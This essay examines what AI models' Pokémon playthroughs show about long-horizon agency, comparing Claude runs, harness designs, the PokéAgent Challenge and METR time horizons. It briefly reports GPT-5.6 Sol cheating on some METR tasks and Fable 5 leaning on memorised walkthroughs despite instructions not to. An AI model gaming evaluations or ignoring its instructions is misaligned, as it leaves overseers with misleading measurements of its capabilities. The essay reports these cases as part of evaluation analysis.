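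The reset rule could conflict with the plain meaning of an answer. In the first-run market, traders could bet that Claude would be "shutdown for at least a week without finishing the game". SaviorofPlant had meant a pause after which the same game resumed, and tentatively planned to resolve the answer NO if Anthropic gave up on Pokémon altogether. A trader called ahalekelly objected that a permanent shutdown also lasts at least a week. Under SaviorofPlant's plan, traders who bought YES because they expected Claude to fail could have lost their bet even if it did fail.

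## What a finish date shows about long tasks

David Hershey started the Claude project to see how the model handled very long tasks, and many people have taken its progress as a sign of long-horizon agency. This is the ability to pursue one goal through many dependent steps while tracking progress and recovering from mistakes.

Players need the move Strength to push the boulders in Victory Road. To get it, they have to find a set of gold teeth in the Safari Zone and return them to the warden. Claude Opus 4.5 walked past the teeth on its first visit, although it had mentioned Strength earlier. More than 100,000 steps later, it identified what it was missing and quickly found its way back using its notes, which held information from far outside its context window.

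One critic of this reading argues that agents finish largely because of the game's design. A player cannot lose a badge or undo a victory over a gym leader, so a model with a fair chance at each puzzle will "fail upwards" to the end. If an agent has a constant chance *p* of solving an obstacle on each step, it needs 1/*p* steps on average, and the average length of the whole run is the sum of these over all the obstacles. A weak agent still finishes, only later, so finishing Pokémon is weak evidence of reliability. In a task where any mistake is final, the chances multiply instead, and an agent that is 99.9% reliable on each step gets through 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000).

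For some models *p* was practically zero, so a finish date is still evidence that a model did better than that. One of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs ended after 35,000 actions because the model never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill.

### Where Claude got stuck

One or two bad obstacles can account for most of such a sum, as happened with Opus 4.5. It took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co. and then just over 50,000 to get out. The card key it needed was lying on the floor, but Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the key for an unimportant character. After weeks of checking the same floors, it picked up the key on one visit for no apparent reason.

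Opus 4.5 took about 8,000 steps to get through the Safari Zone. It then needed 112,000 steps to find the key in the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. It could not work out which switch did what, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. By the time it was stuck in Victory Road, it had used about 230,000 steps. The mansion and Victory Road together made up roughly 70% of the run.

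These four stretches total 199,000 steps, which leaves a plausible 31,000 for everything else. The 112,000 steps that Planned Obsolescence attributed to Opus 4.7 therefore fit Opus 4.5's time in the mansion.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, a large improvement, and then got stuck there for months. It did not recognize the floor switches that the boulders have to land on. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities for this to work.

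Opus 4.7 recognized the switches and got through, but with difficulty. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch to the left, yet nearly a day passed before it kept pushing the boulder that way. At the end, it lost a close battle to the Champion, bought healing items, and won on a later attempt.

Efficiency improved more from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Finish dates don't show this, because Opus 4.7 was the only one of the three to finish.

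### Vision, memory and strategy

A regular viewer of the stream attributed Opus 4.6's failure in Victory Road mostly to reasoning and strategy, with some weakness in visual memory. Poor eyesight seemed the obvious cause because Anthropic had improved the model's vision for Opus 4.7, but the viewer reported that Opus 4.6 could see that the switch tile looked different and dismissed it as an item or floor decoration. By the same account, it also rarely thought to find the target before moving the boulder. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

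The deleted note is the best evidence for this. If Opus 4.6 had been unable to see the tile, a description of it would not have helped. But the account rests on one person's recollection of a months-long stream, and better vision could also have made the tile harder to dismiss.

People had argued about the same three causes since the first weeks of the stream. The essay *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* blames Claude's trouble on poor memory and executive function (planning, setting priorities and holding several goals at once). In one run, Claude lost a battle, reappeared outside Mount Moon, and deleted all its notes on the cave because it believed it had already got through. A commenter replied that the essay should treat memory, vision and executive function separately, and guessed that Claude's executive function might already match a human's. The commenter added that people get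 stuck too, and recalled failing as a child to find the way out of the first room, as Claude 3.0 Sonnet had.

A better memory does not always help. *Research Notes*, which compares three models on nearly identical harnesses, describes o3 as the best at using its earlier context but the worst at abandoning an error in it. o3 once used 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, on something it had misidentified as a Pokémon Center. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw less but was quicker to reject its earlier statements as nonsense. The models also tracked elapsed time poorly, so they often failed to write down the solution to a puzzle that had taken them a very long time.

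Written notes can preserve an error for even longer. In an early test by qingze, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on that note over the screen for its remaining 1,800 turns. Memory and judgment are hard to separate in these runs because an agent that relies on notes has to judge what to write and when to stop relying on it.

### What else changed between the runs

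For Opus 4.7, Hershey added two tools to the harness, one for zooming in on part of the screen and one for storing screenshots, and let Claude queue more button presses in one step. He probably added the zoom tool because of the Victory Road switches, but Opus 4.7 could see those without it. The stored screenshots helped it find a Pokémon Center it had walked past. Hershey had earlier removed the second model that criticized Claude's play, hints for interpreting the screen, and some general advice in the prompt.

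The new tools probably didn't determine the outcome, but nobody has run Opus 4.6 on the new harness to check. Several readers of the best account of the run asked for that comparison. A full run is too slow and expensive to repeat casually.

The longer button sequences also changed how much play a step covers. A viewer who followed both runs suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it took fewer steps. In qingze's test, Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per turn, so its 2,000 turns came to about 6,600 presses. A harness that allowed one press per turn would have recorded more than three times as many steps for the same play.

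*Continual Harness* avoids this problem by counting button presses, and *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts game frames. To win the first badge in Pokémon Blue, Grok 4.6 needed 477,140 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474, and Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021. The human record is about 40,435. All three models finished the task, but Grok 4.6 took about three times as many frames as Claude Opus 5.

Luck matters as well, because each Claude model had one main run. Opus 4.7 threw away the item that teaches Dig, a move for escaping from caves. Earlier Claude models had lost progress by using Dig when confused, and one went back to the start of Mount Moon this way more than 100 times. Some viewers thought that discarding the item was lucky. Another thought that using Dig would only have delayed Opus 4.7, since it had good notes and could solve the boulder puzzles again.

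The last difficulty is that the models' training data included text about the game. Pokémon Red is among the most thoroughly documented video games, and Claude and Gemini both regularly recalled facts from walkthroughs. When Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished the remake, FireRed, from screenshots alone, qingze tried to replicate the result. qingze noticed only afterwards, in the logs of the model's reasoning, that such knowledge had played a role. The instructions had told Fable 5 not to rely on its memory of Pokémon.

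Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns, for $65.40. But at turn 78 it had already noted that it would need to collect Oak's Parcel, which first came up in the game 141 turns later. It also recognized a minor trainer from his opening line and tried to recall his team. The game was in Chinese, yet the model's notes used the English place names.

For comparison, qingze ran Fable 5 in the same harness on a Chinese copy of Pokémon Crystal, which is set mostly in another region. It never got past Route 29, near the start, in 763 turns over three attempts. It recalled the rough plot of Crystal but not the details, and qingze concluded that how fluently it played depended on how precisely it recalled a game.

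This was one small test, and Route 29 may just have an awkward layout. Gemini and GPT-5.1 have finished Crystal with more help from their harnesses, so an agent can manage without detailed memories if it gets other support. Recalling facts also doesn't guarantee good play. *Research Notes* reports that all three models knew where Professor Oak first appears but still mistook his assistant for him. A model that has memorized the order of the game's tasks can skip much of the planning that a test of long-term planning should require, but it still has to carry out those tasks, such as solving the boulder puzzles.

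### How much help makes a fair test

Julian Bradshaw argued for counting Gemini's second run in Sketchy's market, but he prefers a sparse harness for measuring models. qingze quotes his view that models should manage the game "mostly on their own without specialized tools." If the harness stays thin and roughly constant, a new model that gets further probably does so because it is better, but if the developer keeps improving the harness, the result partly reflects the developer's skill.

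The opposing argument is that people seldom use a model without a harness. Karten and colleagues point out in *Continual Harness* that programmers already work with models through software that supplies tools and memory. A test that withholds these parts could underestimate what the complete system can do. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. Comparing two models requires giving them the same harness, while finding out whether a machine can do the job calls for the best harness available. The date on which "an AI" finished Pokémon doesn't separate these two questions.

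The PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition, tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Karten and colleagues describe each entry by its tools, memory, feedback, any extra training and how it presents the game, and they ran five models on the same harness. Agents had to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, and the game kept running while they thought. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished.

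| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Winning team, Heatz | 40 min |
| Average human | 1 h 22 min |
| Best entry using only an LLM and harness | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash on the shared harness | about 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the shared harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

Heatz had a language model split the route into parts and write a program for each, then trained small neural networks to imitate and improve on those programs. The networks could act much faster than a language model can.

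Both the harness and the model had large effects on performance. Leading models with no harness completed effectively none of the task, and models in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code lost track of their progress. With the harness held constant, Gemini 3 Flash was several times faster than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also took three times as long on one try at the first gym as on another, so a single livestreamed run of the whole game is weak evidence of a model's typical speed.

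In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues let the model improve its own harness while it played. At regular intervals, it reviewed its recent moves for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, then rewrote its instructions, helper agents, routines and notes without restarting the game. On the first three gyms of Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all the milestones at a median cost of $130. With a minimal harness that it could not revise, it reached 98% of them for $215.

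The weakest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the minimal harness and did worse when it revised its own harness. Revising a harness takes the same judgment as taking good notes, and a poor revision can do lasting harm. In an earlier run of Yellow Legacy, Gemini wrote a faulty tool for choosing a destination, added a note telling itself to trust the tool, and was stuck for 1,003 turns.

The 98% is far above the zero from the competition, but the conditions were different. The minimal harness included a text map of the area around the player, which the models need because they read the screen so poorly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger than the models many of the entrants had used. With the map, Gemini could do nearly everything else on this stretch without specialized helpers.

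The paper also directly compares how two models recover from being stuck. On Crystal, with the same harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models at first avoided the holes in a lighthouse floor, though stepping into one was the way forward. Gemini 3 Pro did so after running out of other ideas, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took 16,403 turns to get the badge that depends on the lighthouse. This comparison is better evidence that models have improved at long tasks than the finish dates of two models with different harnesses.

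### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures long tasks in another way. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. In its standard form, the estimate assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

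1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2.

The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

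A time horizon controls for several things that a finish date does not. It draws on many tasks, so one badly drawn switch cannot hold a model back for months. Humans do the same tasks, which puts the results on a common scale. It is also based on success rates, whereas a livestream usually shows one attempt. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate from 5% upward. Claude's victory in a game that takes people 26 hours therefore does not show that Opus 4.7 has a 26-hour horizon.

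The two measures can also give very different results. When Opus 4.5 could complete about half of five-hour programming tasks, it was spending weeks in Pokémon looking for a key on the floor of an office building. Anyone judging it by Pokémon would have badly underestimated its ability to do long programming tasks.

METR's measure has its own weaknesses, especially for the longest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the earlier set took people 16 hours or more, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Pokémon has the advantage of being longer than almost all of those tasks. Scoring rules matter here too. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes.

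The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Pokémon doesn't test that kind of judgment, since it is always clear whether the player has won.

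### A forecaster's use of the game

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published an 80% forecast on game play in Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026, and it had come true by August. Her wording set a ten-year-old's play as the standard, limited the help and ruled out special training on the game, so it dealt with several of the problems above. Fable 5's 50-hour FireRed run easily met the limit on help. Whether it matched a ten-year-old is less certain, because nobody timed any ten-year-olds, but it was not far from the 30 hours an average player needs.

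In August, Cotra based her own argument on computation. She estimated that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and a leading model about 4 × 10^11 for each token, the unit of text it processes. At those rates, 30 hours of a child's play takes about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, as many as a model uses to process 270 million tokens. If Fable 5 processed fewer tokens than that, it learned the game more efficiently than the child. Anthropic has not published how many tokens it processed, and the comparison leaves out the computation used in training, when the model read the walkthroughs.

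Cotra included a game to see how far an agent could "test things out and improve" over several hours of play, without help designed for that game. FireRed is a poor test of this if the model started with knowledge of much of the route, as qingze's logs suggest. The forecast came true as written, but the run provides less evidence about learning than she had hoped.

She guarded against this in her harder forecast. She gave a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI that had not trained on guides to *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that was not yet out, would win it about as often as a top player. In August, Planned Obsolescence judged that this had not happened. Agents using a harness built for the game had won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of the 21 runs two levels higher.
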